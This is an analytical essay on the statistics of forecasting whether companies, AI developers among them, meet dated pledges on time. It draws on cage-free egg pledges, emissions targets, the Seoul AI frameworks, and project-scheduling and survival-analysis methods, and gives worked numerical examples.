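The fulfillment rate for older pledges, about 93%, was a poor guide to the rate for pledges due in 2025. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* reports that by February 2026, companies had fulfilled only 64% of all pledges due in 2025 or earlier, and most of the fulfilled pledges were older ones. If each company made one pledge, about 2,150 had fallen due and companies had fulfilled about 1,375. Roughly 1,065 of those were older pledges, which leaves about 310 of the 1,000 or so due in 2025, or around 30%.

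The comparison is slightly unfair to the 2025 group, because advocates counted those pledges within months of the deadline, before some companies had reported, and the older pledges had more time to be "met late". But late reporting can't explain the whole difference. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, June 2025) described how companies assured advocates for years that they were on track, until Walmart, Kroger and Target backed out and others quietly removed their pledges.

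The Beta formula assumes that the next pledge comes from the same pool as the earlier ones, which wasn't true here. Faunalytics notes that companies often set deadlines in response to campaigns, or adopted a benchmark date, without working out how long the change would take. 2025 was the most popular deadline. Companies that chose an earlier date had probably looked at their suppliers first, or had less to change. The Seoul deadline looks more like the 2025 deadlines, since it was the date of a summit and the signatories needed very different amounts of time to prepare.

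### Choosing the reference class

Most pledges belong to several classes, and the classes can have very different base rates. The table below gives the prior from each of the records above. The last column gives the updated estimate after one "on schedule" report, using the likelihood ratio of 3 from the earlier example.

| Reference class | Share met | Prior | After one report |
|---|---|---|---|
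| Cage-free pledges due by 2024 | About 1,055 of 1,147 | 92% | 97% |
| Emissions targets, leaving out the vanished ones | 633 of 721 | 88% | 96% |
| Emissions targets, counting the vanished ones as unmet | 633 of 1,041 | 61% | 82% |
| Seoul signatories with a finished framework near the deadline | 9 of 16 | 56% | 79% |
| Seoul signatories that fulfilled every component | 6 of 16 | 39% | 66% |
| Cage-free pledges due in 2025 | About 30% | 30% | 56% |
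| Better Chicken Commitment pledges due by 2025 | 6% | 6% | 16% |

The choice of reference class can affect the estimate much more than a progress report does. Using the 2025 cage-free pledges instead of the older ones divides the prior odds by about 27. A reader would need three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, to make up the difference, and a twelve-month commitment may not produce that many.

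The last row is a companion pledge from the same movement, covering chickens raised for meat and often made by the same sort of company to the same advocates. It has five requirements, including more space and slower-growing breeds. Faunalytics attributes the gap partly to complexity, since a cage-free pledge requires one change and this one requires several, some of them expensive. The campaign is also newer. The true rate may be somewhat above 6%, because 76% of the companies with deadlines of 2025 or earlier have not publicly reported their progress.

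A single company can belong in two classes. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2% of its US hotels complied with its cage-free commitment in 2025, compared with 0% in Greater China, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026). The source is a press release by campaigners, who had good reason to choose a striking example, but the figures are IHG's own. IHG's general reliability would have been little help in forecasting either number. The much less developed supply of cage-free eggs in Asia probably explains most of the difference.

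So a forecaster should match pledges by what makes them late, which may have little to do with the industry. A promise to publish a policy document by December depends mostly on the company's own staff, and anyone can see whether the document came out, so the Seoul frameworks are a decent match. A promise to secure a company's whole network against theft has many parts and may depend on hardware and software suppliers, so in those ways it is more like the chicken commitment than the cage-free one. That resemblance alone doesn't justify a starting estimate of 6%, but 92% would be much harder to defend.

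When both a broad class and a narrow one seem relevant, the Beta formula can combine them. The broad class sets a and b, and the narrow one supplies m and n. For a large American developer that promises to publish a safety document by a given date, the narrow class is the six Frontier Model Forum companies at Seoul, which all had a finished framework. With a = b = 1, six out of six gives 7/8, or 88%.

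The emissions targets can serve as the broad class, with a rate of 61%. The forecaster then has to decide how many AI pledges that record is worth. If she enters all 1,041 companies at full weight, the prior is 639/1,047, or 61%, and the six AI companies make no visible difference. That treats a promise about emissions as being just as informative as a promise about AI safety. Suppose instead that she lets the whole emissions record count for ten pledges. Then a is 6.1, b is 3.9, and the prior is:

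(6.1 + 6) / (10 + 6) = 12.1/16 = 76%

If she lets it count for only two, the prior is 90%. No study gives the right weight, because nobody has yet compared how AI companies and other companies keep dated promises. She can at least try several weights and see whether her decisions change.

Three of the six companies in the narrow class had a framework before they signed, so only Meta, Microsoft and Amazon produced a new one for the deadline. Counting only those three, a record of three out of three gives an estimate of 4/5, or 80%, with a = b = 1, and 70% if the emissions record is weighted as ten pledges. These estimates are better for a developer promising new work.

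These choices let a forecaster pick a class that supports what she already thinks. An admirer of the company can cite the older egg pledges, while a critic can cite the chicken pledges. The best protection is to write down the class, the count and the weight, along with the prior from the next most plausible class, before reading the first progress report. If the two priors are 80% and 47%, she should use both in the later calculations, as she would with a strict and a lenient definition.

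## From reported progress to a completion date

A prior such as 80% covers the whole period up to the deadline. If the company reports halfway through that it has finished half the work, a reader can't update that figure without some idea of how long the other half will take. A simple model divides the work into stages and gives each a completion rate, the chance per month that the company finishes the stage if it hasn't already. We assume for now that all the company's reports are true, although real readers can't count on that.

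### The two-stage example

In this invented example, a developer promises to have a new system for monitoring its AI agents in place within twelve months. It has to finish building the system (stage one) and then test it (stage two). Each stage has a completion rate λ of 0.25 per month, so a stage takes four months on average (1/0.25).

After t months the developer has finished neither stage, only stage one, or both. Call the probabilities p0, p1 and p2.

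To find p0, cut the t months into n short intervals. The chance of finishing stage one in any one interval is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all n without finishing is (1 − λt/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches:

p0 = e^(−λt)

For p1, suppose the developer finishes stage one at month s. The probability density for that moment is λe^(−λs), and the chance that stage two then stays unfinished until month t is e^(−λ(t−s)). Their product is λe^(−λt), which no longer contains s. Every moment between 0 and t therefore contributes equally, and adding them up gives:

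p1 = λt e^(−λt)

The rest of the probability belongs to finished work:

p2 = 1 − p0 − p1

At the deadline, λt is 0.25 × 12 = 3, so:

p0 = e^(−3) = 0.050

p1 = 3 × 0.050 = 0.149

p2 = 1 − 0.050 − 0.149 = 0.801

The chance of being on time is therefore 80% at the start. The rate of 0.25 was chosen to match the 80% prior from the three companies that wrote new frameworks for the Seoul deadline. A reader who also wants to use the 47% prior can lower the rate to about 0.13.

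Now suppose six months pass and the reader knows only that the work is unfinished. At month 6, λt is 1.5, so p0 is 0.223, p1 is 0.335 and p2 is 0.442. She can rule out p2. The chance that the developer has finished stage one is then:

0.335 / (0.223 + 0.335) = 0.60

If it has, only stage two is left, and the chance of finishing that in the remaining six months is 1 − e^(−1.5) = 0.777. If it hasn't, it must finish both stages in six months, and the chance of that is 0.442, the same as it was for the first six months. Weighting the two cases gives:

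(0.60 × 0.777) + (0.40 × 0.442) = 0.643

The estimate falls from 80% to 64%, although nobody has reported a problem, because the developer initially had a 44% chance of finishing in the first half of the year and did not finish by then.

If the developer truthfully reports at month 6 that it has finished stage one, the estimate rises to 78%. If it truthfully reports that it hasn't, the estimate falls to 44%. The same model also gives revised dates:

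| What the reader knows | Chance of meeting the deadline | Even chance of completion by | 80% chance of completion by |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | Month 6.7 | Month 12.0 |
| Month 6, work unfinished | 64% | Month 10.2 | Month 15.0 |
| Month 6, stage one finished | 78% | Month 8.8 | Month 12.4 |
| Month 6, stage one unfinished | 44% | Month 12.7 | Month 18.0 |

With the lower rate, the chance of meeting the deadline starts at 47%. It falls to 35% if the work is unfinished at month 6, then rises to 55% or drops to 19%, depending on the progress report.

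The model also gives a likelihood ratio, which was hard to estimate for a sentence like "on schedule". Among commitments of this kind that are unfinished at month 6, the developer has finished stage one in (0.60 × 0.777)/0.643 = 72% of those that will be on time and (0.60 × 0.223)/0.357 = 37% of those that will be late, a ratio of 1.9. Even a completely honest report that stage one is finished is therefore weaker evidence than in the earlier example, where the ratio was 3. A report that stage one is unfinished moves the odds slightly more, by a factor of 2.3 toward lateness, because the reader already expected the developer to have finished it.

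A report of progress is also weaker evidence that a developer will meet its deadline if the report arrives late. A developer that has finished stage one by month 9, but not stage two, has only a 53% chance of meeting the deadline. If it is still on stage one at month 9, the chance is 17%.

### When a long wait is a bad sign

A constant completion rate has an odd consequence. A stage that has already taken six months will take another four on average, and so will one that the developer started this morning. The expected wait for a stage never shrinks, but it never grows either. (For the whole commitment it does shrink, from 8 months at the start to 5.6 at month 6, because the reader gradually becomes more confident that the developer has finished stage one.)

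Many real delays aren't like this. If a stage is held up by something nobody has worked out how to fix, each extra month is a sign that the problem is hard. A heavy-tailed distribution, in which very long durations are rare but not negligible, captures this. One example is:

chance that a stage lasts longer than t months = (8 / (8 + t))³

The average wait here is also four months, but after t months without success, the expected remaining wait is (8 + t)/2 months. After six months it is seven months, and after a year it is ten.

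| Time already spent on the stage | Chance of finishing within six more months, constant rate | The same, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 81% |
| 6 months | 78% | 66% |
| 12 months | 78% | 54% |

The two models nearly agree at the start, so a forecaster can't use her prior to choose between them. If she is unsure of the rate, she should still expect something like the heavy-tailed pattern, because a long wait is evidence that the rate is low.

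With a constant rate, the reader only needs to know that the developer has finished stage one, but with a heavy tail, the date it finished also matters. Under the heavy tail, a developer just starting stage two has an 81% chance of finishing it within the next six months, while one that has already spent five months testing has a 68% chance. Recording the date of every milestone is therefore useful, even when the current model doesn't use it.

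In other stages, the expected remaining wait gets shorter as time passes. If a developer opens a draft to public comment for 60 days, for example, the expected wait falls by one day each day. The model should use a fixed duration for any formal process that has one.

### Commitments that are never met

In both models, the developer eventually finishes everything. But most of the companies that signed the earlier Seoul pledges and were more than a few months late still had no framework by the end of 2025.

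The standard fix comes from medical statistics, where researchers allow for a share of patients who will never relapse. Here it is a share of commitments that the company will never meet. Suppose the share is 10% and the other 90% follow the two-stage example. The initial chance of being on time is then 0.90 × 0.801 = 72%. If the work is unfinished at month 6, the chance that it belongs to the never-met group has risen to:

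0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.558) = 17%

The 0.558 is the chance that ordinary work is unfinished at that point. The chance of being on time is therefore 0.83 × 0.643, or about 54%, compared with 64% when the model had no group of commitments that are never met. If the work is still unfinished at the deadline, the probability that it will never be finished is 36%. If it is still unfinished a year later, that probability is 86%, and the company's statement that the work is delayed is weak evidence that it will be finished.

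A base rate from earlier pledges already includes the ones that companies never met, so there is a risk of counting those failures twice. A reader who took her 80% from such a record should keep it at 80% and compensate by raising the completion rate of the other commitments, in this case to about 0.31. The estimate at month 6 is then 60%.

The estimate also depends on where the commitments that are never met stall. If they all stall in stage one, a report that the developer has finished stage one rules out the never-met group, and the estimate returns to 78%. If they stall later, because the developer builds the monitoring system at the usual speed but is never willing to turn it on since it slows the agents down, the same report leaves the estimate at about 62%. Before giving a company much credit for an early milestone, a reader should ask whether the people who could block the work have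 had to agree to anything yet.

Commitments can also end by announcement. A company may openly retire its promise or replace it before finishing the work, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. Statisticians call these endings competing risks, because whichever comes first prevents the others. Suppose that the developer withdraws an unfinished commitment at a rate μ of 0.02 per month. The chance that it meets the original commitment by month T is:

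(λ / (λ + μ))² × [1 − e^(−(λ+μ)T) × (1 + (λ + μ)T)]

The fraction λ/(λ + μ) is the chance that the developer finishes a stage before withdrawing the commitment. It is squared because there are two stages. The bracket is the earlier formula for p2 with λ + μ in place of λ. At month 12, the chance that the developer has met the commitment is 0.857 × 0.834 = 0.71. The chance that it has withdrawn the commitment is 12%, and the chance that it is still working on it is 17%.

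Leaving the withdrawn commitments out when checking the forecast against results is the same mistake as leaving out the emissions targets that companies stopped mentioning. It gives 0.71/(0.71 + 0.17), or 81%, and removes the withdrawals from the record.

### Forecasting from measured progress

A report that the developer has finished a stage is crude, and sometimes a company could give more detail. For example, if it promised to put 100 internal systems behind new access controls, it might be able to count how many it has done. Engineers and construction managers have methods for turning such counts into a completion date. None of the tests described below involved AI safety work.

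The best-known method is earned value. *Using Monte Carlo Simulation to Evaluate Performance of Forecasting Models* (Ead, 2020) gives the formulas. Planned value is the share of the budget allotted to work that should be finished by now, and earned value is the share allotted to work that is finished. Dividing earned value by planned value gives a schedule index, and an index below 1 means the project is behind.

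Suppose that each of the 100 systems has the same budget and that the twelve-month plan calls for finishing 26 by month 4, 38 by month 5 and 50 by month 6. At month 6 the developer has finished 32, so its index is 32/50 = 0.64. The index is a poor guide to dates because it always returns to 1 when the developer finishes the hundredth system, even if that is years late.

Earned schedule avoids the problem by measuring progress in time. It finds the moment at which the plan called for the amount of work that the developer has now done. The plan reaches 32 systems halfway between months 4 and 5:

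earned schedule = 4 + (32 − 26)/(38 − 26) = 4.5 months

The developer has taken six months to do four and a half months of planned work. If it does the rest at the planned pace, it will finish 1.5 months late, at month 13.5. If it keeps falling behind at the same rate, it will finish at month 16 (12 × 6/4.5). In Ead's simulations, the first assumption was more accurate early in a project, and the second was more accurate after about 30% progress. This project is at 32%, only just past that point, so month 16 is the better guess.

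Earned schedule gives a single date without showing how uncertain it is. *Probabilistic forecasting of project duration using bayesian inference and the beta distribution* (Kim and Reinschmidt, 2009) proposed a method that gives a range of dates. Projects tend to start slowly, speed up and then slow down, so a graph of total progress is roughly S-shaped. The method starts with the original estimate of the project's duration and revises it using Bayes' rule as progress figures arrive.

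A simplified version uses three possible durations. Its S-curve is 3u² − 2u³, where u is the fraction of the total time that has passed, and it reproduces the plan above. Progress figures have a typical error of 10 percentage points, so the fit is exp(−d²/200), where d is the gap in percentage points between the curve and the reported 32%.

| Duration | Prior | Expected progress at month 6 | Fit | Posterior |
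|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 60% | 50.0% | 0.20 | 24% |
| 15 months | 30% | 35.2% | 0.95 | 59% |
| 18 months | 10% | 25.9% | 0.83 | 17% |

The last column is each prior multiplied by its fit, divided by the sum of those products. One progress figure lowers the chance of finishing in twelve months from 60% to 24%. The result still depends on the prior, which an outsider can take from a reference class instead of the company's plan.

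A year later, Kim and Reinschmidt (2010), in *Probabilistic forecasting of project duration using Kalman filter*, combined earned schedule with the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a moving object, such as an aircraft, from imperfect measurements. They used it to track how many months behind plan a project is and how fast that delay is growing. Each time a report arrives, the filter compares the reported delay with the one it predicted and corrects its estimates by a fraction of the difference.

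Suppose that before the report at month 6, the filter predicts a delay of 1.0 month, growing by 0.1 months each month. The variance of the predicted delay is 0.30 and the variance of the measurement error is 0.20. The fraction, called the gain, is:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6

The measured delay is 1.5 months, which is 0.5 more than predicted. The new estimate of the delay is:

1.0 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.3 months

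The estimated growth in the delay also increases, because a longer delay than predicted suggests that the project is slipping faster. If the covariance between the two estimates is 0.06, the gain for the growth estimate is 0.06/0.50 = 0.12, and the new estimate is 0.1 + (0.12 × 0.5) = 0.16 months per month.

By this estimate the developer has done 6 − 1.3 = 4.7 months of planned work. The remaining 7.3 months of work will go at 0.84 times the planned speed and take 8.7 months, so the forecast moves from month 13.8 before the report to month 14.7. The filter has adjusted its estimates only part of the way towards the report's worse figures, and the variance of the delay has fallen from 0.30 to 0.12. If the measurements had been less reliable, the gain would have been smaller and the forecast would have moved less.

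It is less clear whether the extra mathematics produces better dates. Kim and Reinschmidt reported that early in a project their S-curve method was much more accurate than earned value or earned schedule, and about as accurate as the critical path method, which needs data on every activity. They demonstrated the Kalman filter on two real projects. But Ead generated 50 artificial construction projects, ran each ten times with random variations in performance, and found that plain earned schedule beat the Kalman filter at every point in the project. Husni, Ibrahim and Abd al-Azim (2014), in *Forecasting project schedule performance using probabilistic and deterministic models*, got the opposite result from a single case study. PM World Library's *Access to new resource related to project scheduling and time management* (2022) summarises that study.

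Five hundred simulated runs are better evidence than one project, but Ead's test was probably a little unfair to the filter because it gave both methods exact progress figures. The filter is designed to handle measurement errors, so it has less to offer when there are none. The simulated projects also ran fairly close to schedule. In the sample of runs that Ead lists, the worst took about a quarter longer than planned. An outsider following a safety commitment has only a few rough figures and should worry about much longer delays. She may as well start with earned schedule, which needs only simple arithmetic, and base her range of uncertainty on how late comparable projects finished.

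### Why percentages mislead

All of these methods assume that finished work stays finished. In *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, Ford and Sterman describe a common way this assumption fails. A project reaches about 90% completion on schedule, then stalls, and takes about twice as long as planned. One senior manager told them that the company's products took 225% of the projected time on average, and that the company could predict a completion date "plus or minus a project".

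The main example is a computer chip called Rattlesnake. The company planned to finish it in 34 weeks and expected no repeated work. At the original deadline, the project appeared 79% complete. Then tests of the prototype revealed major problems, so engineers had to revise the design. Tests of the second prototype found more problems, and they revised it again. They finished in week 81.

A reader who took the 79% at face value would have divided 34 weeks by 0.79 and expected the chip in week 43, which was 38 weeks too early. Another chip, Python, was close to schedule through week 20 and 73% complete at its deadline in week 39. The same calculation gives week 53, but the company finished in week 69 because weekly progress had halved.

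Ford and Sterman attribute the stall to rework that people discover late. Engineers check each finished task but miss some errors, and other people build on the faulty work. When someone notices an error, the task and everything that relied on it go back to the designers. In the base case of their simulation, total work was 55% greater than the project's nominal scope. A percentage that leaves out the rework overstates progress because its denominator is too small. If a project reports 73% completion after doing 73 of a nominal 100 units, but actually needs 155, it is 47% complete.

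A project can stall this way even when everyone reports progress honestly. Python's developers had done most of the tasks on their list, but the list was incomplete. Extra staff might not have helped, because the simulation reproduced the stall even with enough people and money.

Suppose we add rework to the two-stage example, with a one-in-three chance that the tests in stage two fail and the developer has to start again from stage one. The average time to completion rises from 8 months to 12, and the initial chance of being on time falls from 80% to 62%. If the developer truthfully reports at month 6 that it has finished stage one, the chance of being on time is now 56%, compared with 78% when tests never failed. So a reader should find out whether the developer has already tested the work or only built it.

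Hurrying makes the problem worse, and the completion date can hide this. Companies often save time by overlapping tasks, such as starting tests before the design is final. In Ford and Sterman's simulation, overlapping tasks by 50% more than in the base case shortened the project by 22% but left 34% more errors in the finished product. A developer that is short of time could do the same with a safeguard and truthfully announce that it met its date. That would satisfy a lenient definition of the commitment, but it might not satisfy a strict one that requires the safeguard to work.

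The 90% syndrome also suggests that the assumptions behind the more sophisticated methods may be too optimistic. For the Kalman filter, Ead used an optimistic duration of 0.8 times the plan and a pessimistic one of 1.4 times. Rattlesnake took 2.4 times as long as planned and Python took 1.8 times, both longer than Ead's pessimistic case.

### Which safety work has measurable progress?

Earned schedule and related methods need a total amount of work, a plan for how much the company will have done by each month, and a count of what it has done so far. Neither SB 53 nor the European Code requires a company to publish all three for its future safety work, and often the company couldn't.

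| Type of commitment | What a company could count | Main problem with the count |
|---|---|---|
| Put internal systems behind new access controls | Systems converted | The company may convert the easy ones first |
| Publish a safety framework or policy proposal | Stages such as drafting, review and approval | A nearly complete draft can still wait months for approval |
| Secure a network against a skilled attacker | Protections installed | A test attack can reveal that finished work needs redoing |
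| Give a fixed amount of computing power to safety research | Computing hours used | Outsiders rarely see the figures |
| Solve a research problem | Experiments run, papers written | Nobody knows how many it will take |

Earned schedule fits only the access controls well, and even there the estimate depends on which systems are left. If the remaining ones are old or critical to the business, the last 20 will probably take longer than the first 20.

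For a document, the stage model is better than a percentage. Someone who says a policy is 90% written has probably counted pages, but approval by lawyers and executives may take longer than the writing. A statement such as "the board has received the final draft" is more useful because it identifies the stage and leaves less room for interpretation.

A company can easily report an impressive percentage for security because there are many protections to count. But an attacker needs only one way in, so 95 protections out of 100 may provide much less than 95% of the security. As with Rattlesnake, the most informative test comes near the end and can force the company to redesign work it had already counted. A reader should treat the percentage as progress through stage one and wait for the test results.

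OpenAI's pledge of computing power would be among the easiest commitments to measure, because chip use is recorded and each hour of computing counts once it is used. Yet outsiders learned of the alleged shortfall from people familiar with the team's work. A better forecasting method wouldn't fix this lack of disclosure.

Progress on the other half of that pledge, solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years, couldn't be sensibly expressed as a percentage. A year in, the team could have listed its papers, but it couldn't have known whether they were a tenth of the solution or had ruled out one approach among hundreds. A forecaster can still model the completion date of such a goal, using a heavy-tailed distribution and a high probability that the goal is never met. Her estimate will depend mostly on that probability, which a count of papers can do little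 to reduce.

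## When reports are few and irregular

In the two-stage example, the reader knew the completion rate and could get an up-to-date report at month 6. Outsiders can rarely count on either. They have to estimate both the completion rate and the developer's progress so far from two or three reports a year, and the latest report may be months old.

### If the completion rate is unknown

Suppose the reader thinks the rate for both stages is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.10 per month. At the slow rate, a stage takes ten months on average, and the developer has a 34% chance of meeting its twelve-month deadline, compared with 80% at the fast rate. Her initial estimate is the average of these two probabilities, 57%.

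Six months later the work is unfinished. The chance of that is p0 + p1, or e^(−λt) × (1 + λt):

fast rate: e^(−1.5) × 2.5 = 0.558

slow rate: e^(−0.6) × 1.6 = 0.878

The odds were equal to begin with, so the chance that the rate is slow is now:

0.878 / (0.878 + 0.558) = 0.61

Work that is unfinished at month 6 has a 64% chance of being on time at the fast rate and a 25% chance at the slow one. Weighting the two gives:

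(0.39 × 0.643) + (0.61 × 0.245) = 0.40

A reader who was sure of the fast rate would still be at 64%, but most of the gap was there from the start. A reader certain that the rate was 0.16 would also have begun at 57% and would now be at 43%, so learning about the rate from the delay accounts for only about three points. The rest of the earlier confidence came from assuming a rate that no report had confirmed.

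| What the reader knows | On time, if she is sure of the fast rate | On time, if the rate is unknown | Chance that the rate is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 50% |
| Month 6, work unfinished | 64% | 40% | 61% |
| Month 6, stage one finished | 78% | 62% | 50% |
| Month 6, stage one unfinished | 44% | 21% | 71% |

If a developer reports at month 6 that it has finished only stage one, we learn almost nothing about its rate of progress, because a slow developer often hasn't finished stage one by then and a fast one has often finished both stages.

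Exact dates help a little more. If a developer takes s months to finish a stage, the likelihood ratio in favour of the fast rate is 2.5 × e^(−0.15s). A stage that takes four months, the average at the fast rate, gives a ratio of 1.37, which raises the probability that the rate is fast from 50% to 58%. She would need seven such stages, or 28 months of work, to be 90% sure that the rate is fast. The commitment has two stages and lasts a year, so it will end long before she knows how fast this developer works.

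### How an old report loses its value

Now go back to a known rate of 0.25, and suppose that the last report came at month 2 and truthfully said that stage one wasn't done. At month 6 the reader knows only that the whole commitment is still unfinished. If d months have passed since the report, the chance that stage one is still not done is:

p0 / (p0 + p1) = 1 / (1 + λd)

With d = 4 this is 1/2. The chance of being on time is therefore:

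(0.5 × 0.777) + (0.5 × 0.442) = 0.61

Treating the old report as current would give an estimate of 44%, and ignoring it would give 64%. In four months, the report's effect on the estimate has fallen from 20 percentage points to three.

Good news goes out of date more slowly than bad news. A developer that had finished stage one by month 2 has still finished it at month 6, unless testing forces it to start again. With a constant rate, the estimate is 78% however old the announcement is. With the heavy-tailed distribution, the announcement gradually becomes bad news, because each further month without a finish makes a long delay more likely.

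A report's age starts from the date it describes, which can be well before its publication date. A forecaster should record both dates.

### Events that fall between two reports

Suppose one report says at month 3 that stage one is unfinished, and the next says at month 9 that it is finished. The stage ended somewhere in between. Statisticians call such an observation interval-censored and write it as (L, R], here (3, 9]. If S(t) is the chance that a stage lasts longer than t months, the probability of this observation is S(3) − S(9):

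fast rate: e^(−0.75) − e^(−2.25) = 0.367

slow rate: e^(−0.3) − e^(−0.9) = 0.334

The ratio is 1.1, so the pair of reports barely distinguishes the two rates. A reader who dated the milestone to month 9, when she heard about it, would get a ratio of 0.65 and wrongly conclude that the developer was probably slow. Habitually using announcement dates makes every developer look slower than it is, especially those that report least often.

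Using the midpoint, month 6, happens to work well here, but it doesn't always. *Nonparametric Estimation of Transition Intensities in Interval‐Censored Markov Multistate Models Without Loops*, which deals with processes that move through stages and never go back, warns that filling in a missing date can bias the results. Hsu, Long and Alberts (2009) say in *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* that midpoints can distort the early part of a survival curve, but give the right share of events by the end of a study as long as the timing of the examinations is unrelated to the patient's risk. By analogy, guessed dates should be good enough for counting how many commitments a developer met by their deadlines, but riskier for estimating how long the next one will take.

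Turnbull's estimator is the standard way to combine many such observations without guessing dates. Medical researchers use it when they can examine patients only now and then. For example, *Statistical methodologies for evaluation of the rate of persistence of Ebola virus* applies it to the time until male survivors' semen tests negative.

A small invented case shows how it works. A reader has four past commitments:

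| Commitment | Last report of unfinished work | First report of finished work |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Month 6 |
| B | Month 3 | Month 9 |
| C | Month 6 | Month 12 |
| D | Month 12 | None yet |

The method finds the probabilities that make these four observations most likely. It puts A's completion between months 3 and 6, because probability placed there also makes B more likely. It puts C's between months 6 and 9 for the same reason, and D's after month 12. B could belong to either of the first two periods, so the method divides it in proportion to their current probabilities and recalculates until the probabilities stop changing. Here B splits evenly, and each of the two periods gets 1.5/4, or 37.5%. An estimated 37.5% of commitments are finished by month 6 and 75% by month 9, while 25% take more than a year. The method does not estimate when within each period the work ended.

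### When a report appears because something happened

These methods assume that the date of a report is unrelated to the state of the work. Medicine has the same problem, because patients tend to see a doctor when they feel ill. *Summarizing the extent of visit irregularity in longitudinal data* (Lokku, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes a lupus clinic that asked patients to come at least every six months, and more often if they got worse. In an average six-month period, 39% of patients came more than once and 22% didn't come at all. An average over all recorded visits would make the patients look sicker than they were.

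Ignoring the timing of visits can cause large errors. Lokku and colleagues cite a study of Kenyan mothers with HIV in which the estimated prevalence of pneumonia was 2.89% when researchers ignored the timing and 1.48% when they allowed for it. In a trial of help for homeless people, participants who were homeless more often also came in more often. When researchers ignored this, people with a case manager seemed to spend 0.71% more days homeless than those without one. After the correction, they spent 1.64% fewer.

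The timing of a report can also be evidence, separate from its content. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) covers about 670,000 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the time and frequency of the orders predicted survival better than the results did. Doctors presumably order an unusual test, or a test at an unusual hour, because they are already worried about the patient.

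Anthropic's Risk Reports are a little like the lupus visits, since the company can publish them anywhere from three to six months apart. SB 53 ties the timing of framework updates more directly to events, because a material change in the framework starts the 30-day period. But the medical results don't show the direction of the bias for AI companies. Patients visit when their condition worsens, whereas a company might publish after an incident or after a success.

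If a reader knows what makes reports appear, she can correct for it. In the two-stage example, 60% of the commitments that are unfinished at month 6 have got through stage one. Suppose that teams which have finished stage one post two updates for every one posted by a team that hasn't. The share of updates that come from the first group is then:

(0.60 × 2) / (0.60 × 2 + 0.40 × 1) = 75%

Giving each of their updates half the weight brings the figure back to 60%.

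The correction fails when the timing of reports depends on something outsiders can't see. A company might publish when private test results look good, or hold back bad news. Lokku and colleagues explain that data can show whether visits depend on a patient's recorded history, but not whether they also depend on something unrecorded. Few medical researchers attempt the correction. The systematic review *Longitudinal studies that use data collected as part of usual care* found that only one of 44 studies used a method designed for informative visit times. A forecaster following AI companies can at least note whether each report appeared because it was due, because an event required it, or because the company chose to publish.

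### How little two figures establish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates that, of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents completed 23% on their own in March and 46% in October. These figures measure AI capability rather than progress on a safety commitment, and OpenAI did not promise to reach a particular rate by a particular date. But someone who wants to know how soon safeguards have to be ready may be tempted to extrapolate from them.

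There are many lines to extend. Three simple ones pass through both figures:

| Assumption | Rate halfway between March and October | Rate reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The rate grows by the same percentage each month | 32.5% | May 2027 |
| The rate gains the same number of points each month | 34.5% | November 2027 |
| The odds of success grow by the same factor each month | 33.5% | February 2028 |

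The dates are up to nine months apart. A third figure from the halfway point would hardly help a reader tell the three lines apart, because they are within two points of each other there. The reader needs later figures, from when the rate is much higher.

OpenAI has released more than two figures. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the company published monthly success rates in September and a longer series in November. But it updated its methodology in between, so a reader shouldn't join the two series without checking what changed. The earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Its success rates ended in July, so they were at least five weeks old when published. It also excluded data points with fewer than 50 sessions. With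 exactly 50 independent sessions, a rate of 46% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, though OpenAI probably has far more sessions.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the tasks stayed the same, and more data wouldn't remove it. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work in equal amounts, the overall rate would be 52%. If they shifted to three-quarters monitoring, it would rise to 65.5% without any improvement in the agents. Progress reports on safety work have the same weakness when a company changes what it counts.

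### Learning from a developer's other commitments

One commitment can't supply the seven stages the reader needed to be fairly sure of the rate, but a developer working on three commitments at once could finish seven stages in nine or ten months. Statisticians would combine the data from all three with a hierarchical model, which gives each commitment its own completion rate but assumes that the rates for one developer's commitments are somewhat similar. Data from one commitment then change the estimates for the others, and they have a larger effect when the rates are more similar.

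The two-rate example can show this in miniature. Suppose the developer's other commitments have gone through seven stages in a total of 28 months, which makes it 90% likely that their rate is fast. The reader now has to decide how far this applies to the new monitoring system. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the system will go at the developer's usual rate, and otherwise has no idea, the chance that its rate is fast is:

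(0.5 × 0.90) + (0.5 × 0.50) = 0.70

| Chance that the usual rate applies | On time, at the start | On time, if unfinished at month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 40% |
| 50% | 66% | 48% |
| Certain | 75% | 58% |

She must include unfinished stages in the pool. If the same developer also has one stage that has been open for twelve months, the chance that its usual rate is fast is 60%, down from 90%. Companies tend to publish lists of completed milestones, which would leave that stage out.

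Some evidence from engineering suggests that pooling helps. For each of three projects, Caron and Ruggeri (2016), in *Project Management in the Oil & Gas Industry*, combined early results with the record of similar past projects to forecast the final cost. When an undersea project was 12% complete, their model predicted a cost of 509 million. Extending the project's own trend gave 218 million, and the actual cost was 523 million. For an onshore project, the model's first forecast was 15% too low, while the two standard formulas gave forecasts about 35% too low. For an offshore platform, pooling made the first forecast worse. The model predicted 103 million and the standard formulas gave 95 and 82 million, but the project cost 89 million. Three projects are too few to show how often pooling improves forecasts, and these forecasts were of costs, whereas forecasting safety commitments means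 predicting dates.

In their model, the past projects count most at the beginning, and the project's own record gradually comes to outweigh them. Closely matching past projects are scarce, as they were for the reference classes. Caron and Ruggeri say a typical engineering company struggles to find more than about five, and an AI developer will often have fewer.

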